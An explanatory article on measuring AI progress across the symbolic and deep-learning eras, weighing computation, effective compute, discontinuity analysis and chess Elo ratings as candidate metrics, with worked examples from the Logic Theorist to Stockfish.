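# Can one measure track AI progress from symbolic systems to deep learning?

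## Two eras of AI and what it means to measure progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as proving theorems, playing chess, diagnosing illnesses and following conversations. John McCarthy coined the name for a research workshop that met in 1956. For decades afterwards, most researchers encoded intelligence by hand as explicit symbols, rules, logic and search procedures. This approach is called symbolic AI, or good old-fashioned AI (GOFAI). A period of statistical methods followed, and since about 2012 the dominant approach has been deep learning, in which researchers train neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data and write very few rules about the subject matter.

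A progress metric is a quantity whose rise over time people take to show that AI has advanced. A single metric that could be plotted from the 1950s to the present would help show how fast AI is moving and whether it has sped up. It is not obvious that any metric works for both symbolic systems and deep learning, partly because researchers in each period had different ideas of success.

### From rules to data

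In 1956, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon completed the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic. They gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, and an expression to prove. The program tried one technique after another until it had derived the expression step by step, with each step following from earlier ones by a rule of inference. It stored every theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. On a computer that did about 15,000 operations a second, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter, about half of them in less than a minute each.

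The Logic Theorist's builders cared as much about how it searched for proofs as about how many theorems it proved. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) estimated that an algorithm that tried every possibility in turn would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems the program proved in minutes. They took this as evidence that the program searched selectively, using rules of thumb like the ones people use, and they offered the program as a theory of how people solve problems. Finding the same proofs by brute force would have given that theory much less support.

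Chess had a simpler test, which was whether the program won. A classical chess program builds a tree of moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches with a formula that its programmers wrote and tuned, and picks the move that leads to the best position the opponent can't prevent. IBM's Deep Blue searched more than a hundred million positions a second this way, and in 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It passed the test even though nobody supposed that Kasparov chose his moves by the same method.

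Expert systems, which companies around the world adopted in the 1980s, answer questions in one narrow domain by applying logical rules drawn from human specialists. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues worked on an early one, MYCIN, in the 1970s. After a physician answered a series of questions about a patient with an infection, MYCIN listed the bacteria that might be responsible in order of probability, gave its reasons, and recommended drugs. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology*, a review article, puts MYCIN's knowledge base at about 500 rules. The system succeeded if specialists would accept its advice, and Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, reported an acceptability rating of 65% for its choices.

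So even within symbolic AI there was no common standard for measuring progress. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026), a philosophical analysis of the field, attributes this to the lack of a shared definition of intelligence. Each research programme tended to judge progress by its own criteria, and the idea of what counted as intelligence changed as machines succeeded at tasks that had seemed hard.

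Symbolic systems did poorly outside the settings their builders had prepared them for. With statistical learning, nobody has to specify the right behaviour in advance. The researcher picks a family of mathematical functions, such as linear classifiers or decision trees, and an algorithm finds the member that best fits a set of examples. A spam filter, for instance, can learn from a few thousand emails that people have already sorted, without hand-written rules. Success meant a low error on examples the algorithm had not seen, ideally with a theorem that bounded the error beforehand. The models stayed simple enough for such theorems. Researchers also had a practical reason to keep them simple, because a model with too much freedom fits the accidents of its examples as well as the pattern in them (overfitting), and making it bigger did not reliably help.

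Deep learning grew out of older work on neural networks. A network passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights, which may now number in the billions or more, to reduce the error on the training data. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, and within a few years much of the field had switched to deep learning. Nguyen credits faster hardware and larger datasets for this success, and points out that deep learning systems reached unprecedented performance even though nobody had a good theory of why they worked.

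Theory gave way to the benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, on which anyone can compare two systems. Developers also use the score to guide their work, keeping the changes that raise it and discarding the rest. Researchers then treat a good score as a sign of broader ability. A high score on ImageNet, for example, suggested that a model could handle images in general, though hardly anyone needs to sort pictures into exactly its categories. Symbolic programs mostly worked in domains too restricted for this kind of large-scale competition, so the later period has left long tables of comparable scores and the earlier one scattered, separate achievements.

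### Inputs, outputs and scales

Candidate progress metrics fall into two groups. Input measures count what goes into AI, such as arithmetic operations, money, training examples, or researchers' working hours. The number of rules in MYCIN, 500, is also an input measure, but it has no counterpart in a neural network. Output measures count what systems can do or bring about, such as theorems proved, games won, errors made on a benchmark, or wages saved. Inputs can change without a matching change in outputs. A company may use ten times as much computation on a model that is barely better, and a better algorithm may produce the same result with a tenth of the computation.

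Output measures differ in how closely they capture what a technology is for. The research group AI Impacts studies the history of technology for clues about the future of AI, and its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) has a useful way of sorting these measures. A "feature", such as the size of a ship, is a good characteristic that falls far short of the whole purpose. A "performance proxy", such as the weight of cotton that one person can clean of seeds in a day, approximates the purpose. A "value proxy", such as the cost-effectiveness of an explosive, is meant to include costs as well. In AI, the number of weights in a network would be a feature, the share of patients for whom a program recommends the right drug would be a performance proxy, and the cost of each correct recommendation would be nearer to a value proxy.

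Progress in even a single technology can be measured in many ways. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight things that a new cotton gin might improve, from how much cotton it can process per minute under perfect laboratory conditions to how many workers it injures. A gin that doubles the amount processed in the laboratory may not reduce injuries at all.

Another difference is which conclusions the numbers support. Statisticians distinguish several types of scale, three of which matter here.

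An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has a fixed unit but an arbitrary zero, so differences can be compared but ratios are not meaningful (20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10). A ratio scale has a fixed unit and a real zero, so "twice as much" is a meaningful claim. Length, money and counts of arithmetic operations are all ratio scales.

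Suppose that judges look at the best AI systems of 2000, 2010 and 2020 and agree that each is better than the one before. They have an ordinal scale with three places on it. Someone who wants a graph must now give the places numbers, and the judges' verdict allows any numbers that keep the order:

| System | First numbering | Second numbering | Third numbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
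| Best of 2010 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Best of 2020 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

The first column shows steady progress, the second a sharp acceleration and the third a slowdown. All three are consistent with everything the judges know. So a ranking, however reliable, can't show how fast progress was or whether it sped up. Measuring a rate requires at least an interval scale, on which a step from 1 to 2 is the same size as a step from 2 to 3.

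Elo ratings, which both chess players and chess programs have, come close to forming an interval scale, on which equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is predicted to score about 76% in a long match, whether the two are rated 1,400 and 1,200 or 2,800 and 2,600. Adding 500 to everyone's rating would not change any prediction, so the zero is arbitrary and a program at 2,800 is not "twice as good" as one at 1,400.

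Test scores may be only an ordinal measure of ability, even though they look like a ratio scale. A program that proves 38 theorems has proved exactly twice as many as one that proves 19, but it may not be twice as able. Newell and colleagues found that the time the Logic Theorist needed rose sharply, perhaps exponentially, with each further step in a proof, so there is no reason to think that the next seven theorems would have been as easy to prove as the first seven. The count also depended on what the program was given to work with. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, took fifteen minutes with the axioms and one helpful theorem, and failed with the axioms alone.

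### How to size a jump

Much of the argument over AI's history is about whether progress came smoothly or in leaps, and that argument needs a definition of a leap. The one that AI Impacts uses is a discontinuity: a sudden gain far above what the earlier trend would lead one to expect, with its size given in years. For a trend that rises by a steady amount each year the calculation is

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rise − years since the last value.

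In AI Impacts' own example, a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development raises it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the development came 95 years early, which is the size of the discontinuity. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those of 100 years or more large, so this one is moderate.

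Because the method subtracts the elapsed time, it doesn't count progress that was merely late as a discontinuity, even if it arrived all at once. If the record had stayed at 600 for a century and then gone to 800, the result would be 100 − 100 = 0.

Many technologies instead grow by a steady percentage. For them, the number of years of progress is ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate), and the discontinuity is again that number less the years elapsed. If the record at 600 had been growing by a third of one per cent a year, which at that point also comes to 2 units, the leap to 800 would be worth about 86 years of progress and the discontinuity would be about 81 years. The formula for linear growth works on an interval scale, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change the result, but the formula for percentage growth divides one value by another and so needs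 a scale with a true zero. Neither formula is meaningful on an ordinal scale.

Deciding what the earlier trend was takes judgment. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points before calling anything a discontinuity. Its researchers assume that a trend is linear or exponential unless it very clearly isn't, favor exponential when in doubt, and take the average rate between the first and last points of the period they consider relevant. They call a jump "robust" only if it clearly breaks with a well-formed trend, since a new point can easily miss a line drawn through a few scattered old ones. These judgments can shift the results somewhat. For chess program ratings, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people in every area) reports a jump of a bit over five years in 2007, while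 *Discontinuous progress in history*, by the group's Katja Grace (2020), reports a point four years ahead of trend in 2008. Both figures are well under the ten-year threshold, as is AI Impacts' figure for AlexNet.

This method can't measure the size of a jump from zero. The number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, and because the past rate was zero, that counts as infinitely many years of progress in a day. AI Impacts excludes such cases because every metric that starts at zero has one. This matters for AI because the first program to score above zero on a task will seem to be an infinitely sudden advance, and the formula can't measure how large that advance was.

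A jump in level is different from a change in the rate of growth. Take the record of 600 units again. In one history, it rises by 2 a year, leaps to 800 at the end of the fifth year, and then goes back to rising by 2 a year. In another, it rises by 40 a year from the start. Both records stand at 800 after five years, and someone who looks only then will measure a discontinuity of 95 years in each. Twenty years later, the first record stands at 840 and the second at 1,600.

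Yearly readings distinguish the two histories. The second would show a discontinuity of 19 years in its first year and a somewhat smaller one in its second. After two in a row, AI Impacts starts a new trend at the third point, and from then on a rise of 40 a year is expected. Real cases often combine a jump with a change of rate. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, leapt in 1987 and then climbed much faster than it had before. Grace counted sharp changes of rate in 15 of 38 technological trends, and in 14 of the 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, though she calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds up, a jump suggests that more fast progress will follow. "Sudden" can therefore mean that AI gained a lot at one moment or that it has gained faster ever since, and a claim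 of sudden progress may be true in one sense but false in the other.

### What a single metric would have to do

A single measure for the whole history of AI has to apply to both symbolic systems and neural networks. This rules out counting hand-written rules, which is no use for assessing a neural network, and counting training operations, which is little use for assessing the Logic Theorist because its methods came from its programmers.

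The metric also has to keep its meaning over time, so that a ten-point gain in 1970 is the same sort of gain as one in 2020. A metric can lose its meaning when a test gets so easy that everyone scores near the top, or when its questions end up in the data developers use to train their models. Nguyen regards the second as a growing problem because training sets are now so large that often nobody can say how much of a benchmark they contain.

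A measure of progress also has to track something people care about, because anyone can construct a quantity that rises smoothly or one that leaps. When choosing which trends to study, AI Impacts left out metrics very far from anyone's concern, giving the number of live fish in Times Square as an example. A more realistic example is a benchmark on which scores rise every year while the systems become no more useful.

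Researchers have proposed four ways to measure AI progress across both eras. The first is to track computation, the amount of arithmetic used to build or run AI systems. The second is to track the best performance on a single task, usually chess, as far back as records go. The third is to combine the results of many tests into one scale of general ability and give each system a single score. The fourth, proposed by some economists and forecasters, is to track AI's effect on the economy through the value it produces or the work it takes over from people. Others think no single number can measure this progress, because AI has many kinds of abilities that have grown at different times and speeds.

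## The case for computation as the measure

Every AI program, whatever its method, runs on a machine that performs a countable number of operations. This makes computation the easiest of the four candidates to apply to both eras. It also forms a ratio scale. Its advocates also believe that AI's abilities in both eras have mostly followed the amount of computation available to researchers.

### Why more computation might mean more ability

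The best-known version of the argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Sutton wrote that researchers keep trying to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first, but that methods able to use ever more computation do better in the long run. He named two such methods, search and learning. Deep Blue relied on search and AlexNet on learning, so on his account they belong to the same history, and a system of hand-written rules like MYCIN was a detour.

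In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) based his argument on thirty years of computer vision. He measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). With 1 MIPS, a program could track a white line against a mottled background. With 10 MIPS it could follow complicated grey patches, and with 100 it could follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a rough three-dimensional sense of a robot's surroundings.

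Moravec also thought that computing power affects which method works best. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were finely crafted by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program can weigh its input against a wide range of hypotheses, but it then has so many adjustable numbers that a learning procedure sets them better than a programmer can. Programs that read printed text followed this course. In the late 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, good text-reading programs used hand-designed detectors to find parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs began to learn unusual typefaces from examples, and later ones learned everything that way. If this holds generally, cheaper computation caused the move from rules to learning, and a chart of computation tracks the cause of that move as well as the periods before and after it. This is the best reason to think that one measure could cover the whole history.

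More computation helped purely symbolic programs too. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP proved a conjecture in Boolean algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a computer that executed 50 million instructions a second, or about 150 trillion in total. The Logic Theorist's computer, at 15,000 operations a second, would have needed about 320 years to perform that many.

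The relative growth of computation and labour also supports using computation as the measure. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), a review of attempts to forecast AI from computation, quotes the independent researcher Carl Shulman's observation that the computation available to AI has grown by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while the human labour applied to it has grown by only a few. If both contribute to progress, the one that grew more probably explains more of it. Shulman adds that some software advances result from hardware advances, because researchers can develop a computation-intensive method only once they have machines to try it on.

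### What the long series show

The longest series measure hardware. Moravec plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy from 1900 to 1997. It rose a thousandfold by 1940 and another millionfold by 1980, and the doubling time shrank from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and about a year in the late 1990s. He compared the human retina with vision programs that do a similar job, and from this he estimated that the whole brain's computing power is 100 million MIPS. He expected cheap computers to reach that level in the 2020s. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, based his forecasts on the same kind of curve. But these charts describe the computer industry, since the price of computing falls whether or not anybody does AI research.

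Moravec's second series is more relevant because it tracks the power of the computers that AI researchers actually used. A typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout the period from 1960 to 1990, while general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold. In the late 1950s the few AI centres had some of the largest machines in the world, which provided a good fraction of 1 MIPS. Then funding shrank and the number of researchers grew, so they spent the gains from better technology on cheaper computers instead of faster ones. A 1-MIPS machine cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 by the middle of the decade and $1,000 in 1990. Chess was the main visible exception, since computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, to 500 MIPS by 1998 and, according to Moravec's *AI's Sudden Boil*, 1,000 by 2000.

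More recent series count training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. A two-year doubling time would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period. The post's main chart runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go.

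The counting itself is simple. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images and went through them 90 times. Each pass over an image took 0.75 billion steps of multiplying and adding, which count as two operations each, and adjusting the weights tripled the work:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

As a check, OpenAI multiplied the rated speed of the two graphics chips that trained AlexNet by the five and a half days they ran, assumed they did useful work at a third of that speed, and got almost the same number. For systems after 2012, OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three. In an addendum that extended the series back to 1959, it aimed only for the right order of magnitude, because many old papers leave out details of the computers used. It found that the doubling time before 2012 was about two years.

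In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues compiled data on 123 milestone systems, several times as many as anyone before them. They found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months for the 19 systems up to 2010, close to the general pace of improvement in computer chips, and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. The research organisation Epoch AI has since extended the record. Its *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run in its list of key findings, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a billion times AlexNet's total.

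| Series | What it counts | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Speed of computers used for AI | 1960–1990 | No growth |
| Moravec | Speed of computers used for AI | 1990–2000 | About 1 year |
| OpenAI | Operations to train well-known systems | 1959–2012 | About 2 years |
| OpenAI | Operations to train the largest systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Operations to train milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months |
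| Sevilla and colleagues | The same, without the very largest systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Operations to train frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months |

The training series show compute growing faster once deep learning arrived. Sevilla and colleagues saw no noticeable discontinuity at the transition, and their results barely change if they start the new era in 2012 instead of 2010. Twelve years of growth at the new rate multiplied training compute by about 40 million, whereas the old rate would have multiplied it by about 110.

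Any jump in training compute came later. Around the end of 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a group of models from large companies appeared that used 100 to 1,000 times as much training compute as other models. That gap equals three to five years of progress at the growth rate since 2010, well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, but 12 to 18 years at the rate before 2010. The jump may also not be real. Sevilla and colleagues sorted models into the large-scale group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. When they looked only at record-setting models, growth was equally fast before and after September 2015.

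The measured growth rate also depends on which systems are included. Sevilla and colleagues mention an analysis that found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020, because the language model GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months, using overlapping data only a few years apart. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the difference to small samples that mix ordinary models with very large ones.

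A more serious disagreement concerns the symbolic era. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend in which training compute grew about 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990. OpenAI's addendum likewise found that AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed, had little effect on how much computation learning systems used. In Moravec's series, however, the computers available to AI programs didn't improve at all between 1960 and 1990.

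Both accounts of computation in the symbolic era, steady exponential growth and stagnation, may be correct. Total operations depend on running time as well as machine speed, and the researchers behind milestone systems presumably had better access to computers than most. Nineteen systems spread over 58 years provide limited evidence, but the growth rate one finds for the era depends on whose computers are counted.

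### What a count of operations leaves out

The training series omit symbolic AI almost entirely, because hand-written programs like MYCIN have no training run. The 19 early systems in the sample of Sevilla and colleagues are all machine learning systems, from a period when most researchers did not work on machine learning. The series therefore tracks only machine learning across both eras.

Counting the operations a program performs when it runs would allow the measure to include symbolic systems, but it changes the order of the systems. Moravec calculated that Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS. AlexNet needs about 1.5 billion operations to label a photograph, so one second of Deep Blue's search used as many operations as AlexNet would need to label about 2,000 photographs. This count puts Deep Blue, a 1997 chess machine, far ahead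 of AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom. Training compute reverses the order, because AlexNet used 5 × 10¹⁷ operations in training and Deep Blue, whose scoring formula its builders tuned with the help of grandmasters, used almost none. Both counts are valid, but a single series would have to use one of them throughout.

Even the unit, MIPS, is doubtful for comparing such different machines. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, commenting on Moravec's paper, noted that a MIPS figure depends heavily on the processor's design and the test program. He accepted it for order-of-magnitude estimates because there was nothing better. Useful speed can also fall far below rated speed. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on a parallel computer with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the workstation on his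 desk.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, raised a harder objection. Moravec's examples of progress that kept pace with hardware were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the bottleneck there. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and they attributed their slow progress to the amount of knowledge they still had to encode. If they were right, there was no reason for abilities on those problems to follow computer speed, and the match Moravec found came from his choice of examples.

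Moravec replied that the founders of symbolic AI had made a giant mistake in thinking they could reach full intelligence by reproducing only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most of what makes people clever is unconscious and takes a great deal of computation as well as knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got vast computing power, but maintained that computing power normally determined the pace of progress. Deep learning has since supported his view for vision, speech and language, though Hanson's researchers would probably have considered language an exception. That doesn't make computation a good measure of what symbolic programs achieved at the time. When Hanson wrote, expert systems improved mainly because people added rules to them, and counting operations doesn't measure that work.

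Within deep learning, too, the amount of computation used can be a poor guide to what was achieved. OpenAI described computation as one input to progress and listed important results that had needed little of it. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days of training (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second). A neural translation system in OpenAI's main series used 79, almost 900 times as much, and had far less influence. According to Epoch AI, most of the growth in training compute since 2010 comes from bigger budgets, with better hardware in a smaller role. A chart of training compute therefore partly shows how much money people were willing to spend on AI, which depends on what they expected as well as on what they had achieved.

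Moravec's earlier forecast shows that processing power alone may reveal little about AI progress. In 1988 he predicted that supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's processing power by 2010, and that this would lead to human-level AI. Alexander recounts that the processing power arrived in 2008, two years early, but human-level AI did not arrive in 2010.

### Correcting for better methods

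Part of the trouble is that the same number of operations achieves more as methods improve. Effective compute is meant to correct for this:

effective compute = operations performed × efficiency gain since a reference date

The efficiency gain is the number of operations the reference method needed to reach a fixed result, divided by the number the best current method needs for the same result.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) reprints the standard estimate as summarized by Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential AI forecast for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020. For that estimate, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown took six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one only until it was as accurate as AlexNet. The best classifier of 2019, EfficientNet B0, reached that accuracy with about 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had used. Across the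 six, the required computation halved about every 16 months.

Suppose someone in 2019 trained a network with EfficientNet's efficiency, using 100 times as many operations as AlexNet. The run's effective compute would be 100 × 44 = 4,400 times AlexNet's. It would use 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, but matching it with 2012 methods would take 2.2 × 10²¹, if the 44-fold efficiency gain still holds at that size.

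A similar unit works for programs that are not neural networks. A mixed integer program is a problem of finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft to send on each route. Commercial software solves these problems with algebra and search, without being trained on examples. Cotra reports that on fixed hardware, the time the best packages took to solve a standard set of these problems halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, which made the software roughly 700,000 times faster over those 21 years. An earlier study by Katja Grace covered six areas, mostly outside machine learning, and Cotra cites her colleague Paul Christiano's estimate that its results imply halving times between 13 and 36 months.

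Algorithms that don't use neural networks improved exponentially for two decades, at a rate not far from that of image classifiers. This is the best evidence that one kind of measure can serve both traditions. But the classifiers' progress is measured relative to AlexNet's training, and the other algorithms' progress relative to the running time of a 1996 solver, with no way to convert between the two units. Comparing how advanced a solver and a classifier were in 2017 would require a task that both can do.

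Effective compute is also very sensitive to the efficiency estimate. In 2020, Cotra assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, and she and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Alexander compares these assumptions with figures that Epoch AI later drew from real data. On Epoch's figures, the physical computation in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and efficiency grew threefold, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold (the factors are rounded). Over five years, 3.6-fold growth compounds to a factor of 600 and 10.7-fold growth to a factor of 140,000. Alexander describes the higher rate as training an AI 10.7 times better each year, but this is an overstatement, because effective compute measures how much computation older methods would need to match the new training run, not how much better the resulting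 AI is.

The main reason for Cotra's error casts doubt on the concept itself. She started from the AlexNet result and lowered it because she thought progress would be slower on a task that researchers couldn't optimise directly. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy tasks, with little room left for improvement, and hard ones at the frontier. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. The efficiency gain therefore depends on the level of performance used to measure it, and the multiple for a frontier training run differs from that for a small one.

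Suppose an old method needs 100 operations to reach level 1 on some test and 100 times as many for each further level, while a new method needs 10 operations for level 1 and only 10 times as many for each further level. The new method is ten times as efficient at level 1, a thousand times at level 3, and a million times at level 6, so no single efficiency gain converts one method's computation into the other's. If the old method stops improving at level 4, the efficiency gain at level 5 is undefined, because no amount of computation would get the old method there.

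Mark Xu, in a discussion that Alexander quotes in the 2022 review, suggested that real algorithms each have an "effective compute regime" in which more computation improves them, and above which the returns fall steeply. Old and new algorithms perform about equally well at small scales. The new ones are better mainly because they keep improving with more computation after the old ones have stopped. Xu labelled his example a guess, but Christiano found something similar in chess programs, where software looks much less important than hardware for reaching the 1995 standard and much more important for reaching the 2015 standard.

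### Projecting the measure backwards

In December 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a longtime critic of such forecasts, asked what effective compute implies about the past. Cotra's model assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a fixed task every two to three years. If that rate also held in earlier years, an old method with enough extra computation should match a new one. Yudkowsky calculated that it should then be possible to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice the computation and no technique invented after 2017. Methods from 2006 should be enough to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. Methods from before deep learning should be enough to reproduce any feat of deep learning from 2021 with about fifty times the computation.

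The last figure follows from the assumption, because the fifteen years from 2006 to 2021 contain between five and seven and a half halvings, which compound to a factor of between 32 and 180. Yudkowsky thought the conclusion was plainly false. In 2006 researchers had only just found a way to train networks of more than a few layers, and he didn't believe that fifty times the hardware would have made up for everything they learned afterwards. In the discussion that followed, Vanessa Kosoy asked whether anybody could scale up a chatbot like ELIZA, a 1960s program that produced its replies from hand-written patterns, until it competed with GPT-3, and nobody in the exchange claimed that this could be done.

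Yudkowsky's wider complaint was that there is no special reason to use computation as the yardstick. He observed that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, answered that he would take a forecast from power consumption seriously if AI's performance had improved systematically as its power consumption rose, and if there were no better candidate. Computation is the better candidate because performance has improved with it. This is a fair answer to the comparison with watts, but it relies on the record of systems that, unlike ELIZA, improve when they get more computation.

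Karnofsky's main defence in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* is that Yudkowsky attacked assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly does not make. Her text supports him. She applied the halving rate to steady improvement and treated separately the chance of a breakthrough that makes a practically impossible task feasible. So she was not committed to the claim about fifty times the computation. But if deep learning was a breakthrough in her sense, the halving rate applies to the years before and after it and does not cover the step between them, which a measure spanning both eras most needs to cover.

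Cotra also replied, more ambitiously, that computation and know-how can always substitute for each other. A person with no idea how to play Go well could in principle search every possible continuation of the game, and a person with no idea how to build a mind could in principle rerun evolution. On this view, know-how reduces the computation needed to do things that were already possible, so every advance, breakthroughs included, is a gain in efficiency. Alexander compares this to an engineer who says that a ship could always reach space if somebody stood it on end and made it long enough. The reply does put every method on one scale, but it relies on an exchange rate between computation and know-how that nobody can measure. Searching all of Go would take vastly more computation than exists in the world, so the efficiency gain of any real Go program over that method is theoretical, and its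 size is a very poor guide to the skill of a program that beats professionals.

Shulman and Xu offer the version that fits the history best. They claim that researchers find a suitable new algorithm soon after the computation for it becomes available, so the best performance at any time follows the computation available then. This would explain why Moravec's hand-crafted programs gave way to learning ones at around 100 MIPS. Yudkowsky's test doesn't refute it, because Shulman and Xu don't claim that old algorithms would keep up if given more computation, and so make no prediction about what the methods of 2006 could do with the hardware of 2021. Kosoy restated the idea but questioned why one smooth relation between computation and performance should persist across very different algorithms. Nobody gives her a reason in the exchanges that Alexander reprints. Checking whether the relation did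 persist requires a measure of performance that does not itself come from computation.

AI progress since 2020 has fit the computational view. Alexander concludes that it came from giant data centres and steady gains in efficiency, as Cotra had assumed, and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not arrived by 2026. Karnofsky had thought such a shift unlikely in the near term, because neural networks had been the main source of breakthroughs for a decade. But every system in this record is a neural network, trained in broadly the same way as the one before it. The record is therefore good evidence that effective compute tracks progress while the method changes little, but it can't show whether the measure would have tracked progress from expert systems to AlexNet.

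## The case for performance on one unchanging task

Chess results measure a program's performance without reference to how much computation it uses. A program wins, draws or loses, and the rules are the same for a hand-written program, a neural network and a human. The argument is that if the task never changes, any change in the results must come from the systems. Comparing them doesn't require agreeing on what intelligence is or looking inside the program.

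The record for chess is also unusually long. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) traces it from an algorithm that Alan Turing worked through by hand, at 15 to 30 minutes a move, because no computer of the time could run it. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program played full games on an IBM mainframe. In 1967 MacHack became the first program to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

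### How chess ratings work

Counting wins would not give a usable series, because the opponents improve too. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, solved this for human players with a rating system that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. It predicts a player's score from the difference between two ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 2021 version of Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, has a rating of 3547, and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, the highest any human has reached, is 2882. For Stockfish, d is therefore 665, 10^(−665/400) is about 0.022, and the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.022, or about 0.98. Carlsen could expect about two points from a hundred games, which might be four draws and 96 losses.

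The result of each game then corrects the players' ratings. A player's new rating is the old one plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant, often 32 for ordinary players. A player rated 1600 has an expected score of 0.24 against an opponent rated 1800, so a win adds 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points.

Both formulas use only the difference between ratings, so ratings from separate pools of players can't be compared. This makes the calculation for Stockfish and Carlsen unreliable. Stockfish earned its 3547 against other programs and Carlsen earned his 2882 against people, and games within each group can't establish the gap between the groups. Adding 300 points to every program's rating wouldn't change the predictions for games between programs, but it would sharply lower Carlsen's predicted score against them. Stefan Pohl, who tests chess programs and publishes a rating list,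 assigns the latest Stockfish a rating of 3905 and calculates the others from there. Pohl (2026) calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks no human or realistic Elo numbers exist for programs so far beyond any human opponent.

Stockfish 18 is rated 3875 on Pohl's list. It is rated 4103 on a list for a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions, which the testing group CCRL posted in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026). The two ratings can't be compared directly, because the formula would then predict that Stockfish 18 should score 79% against itself.

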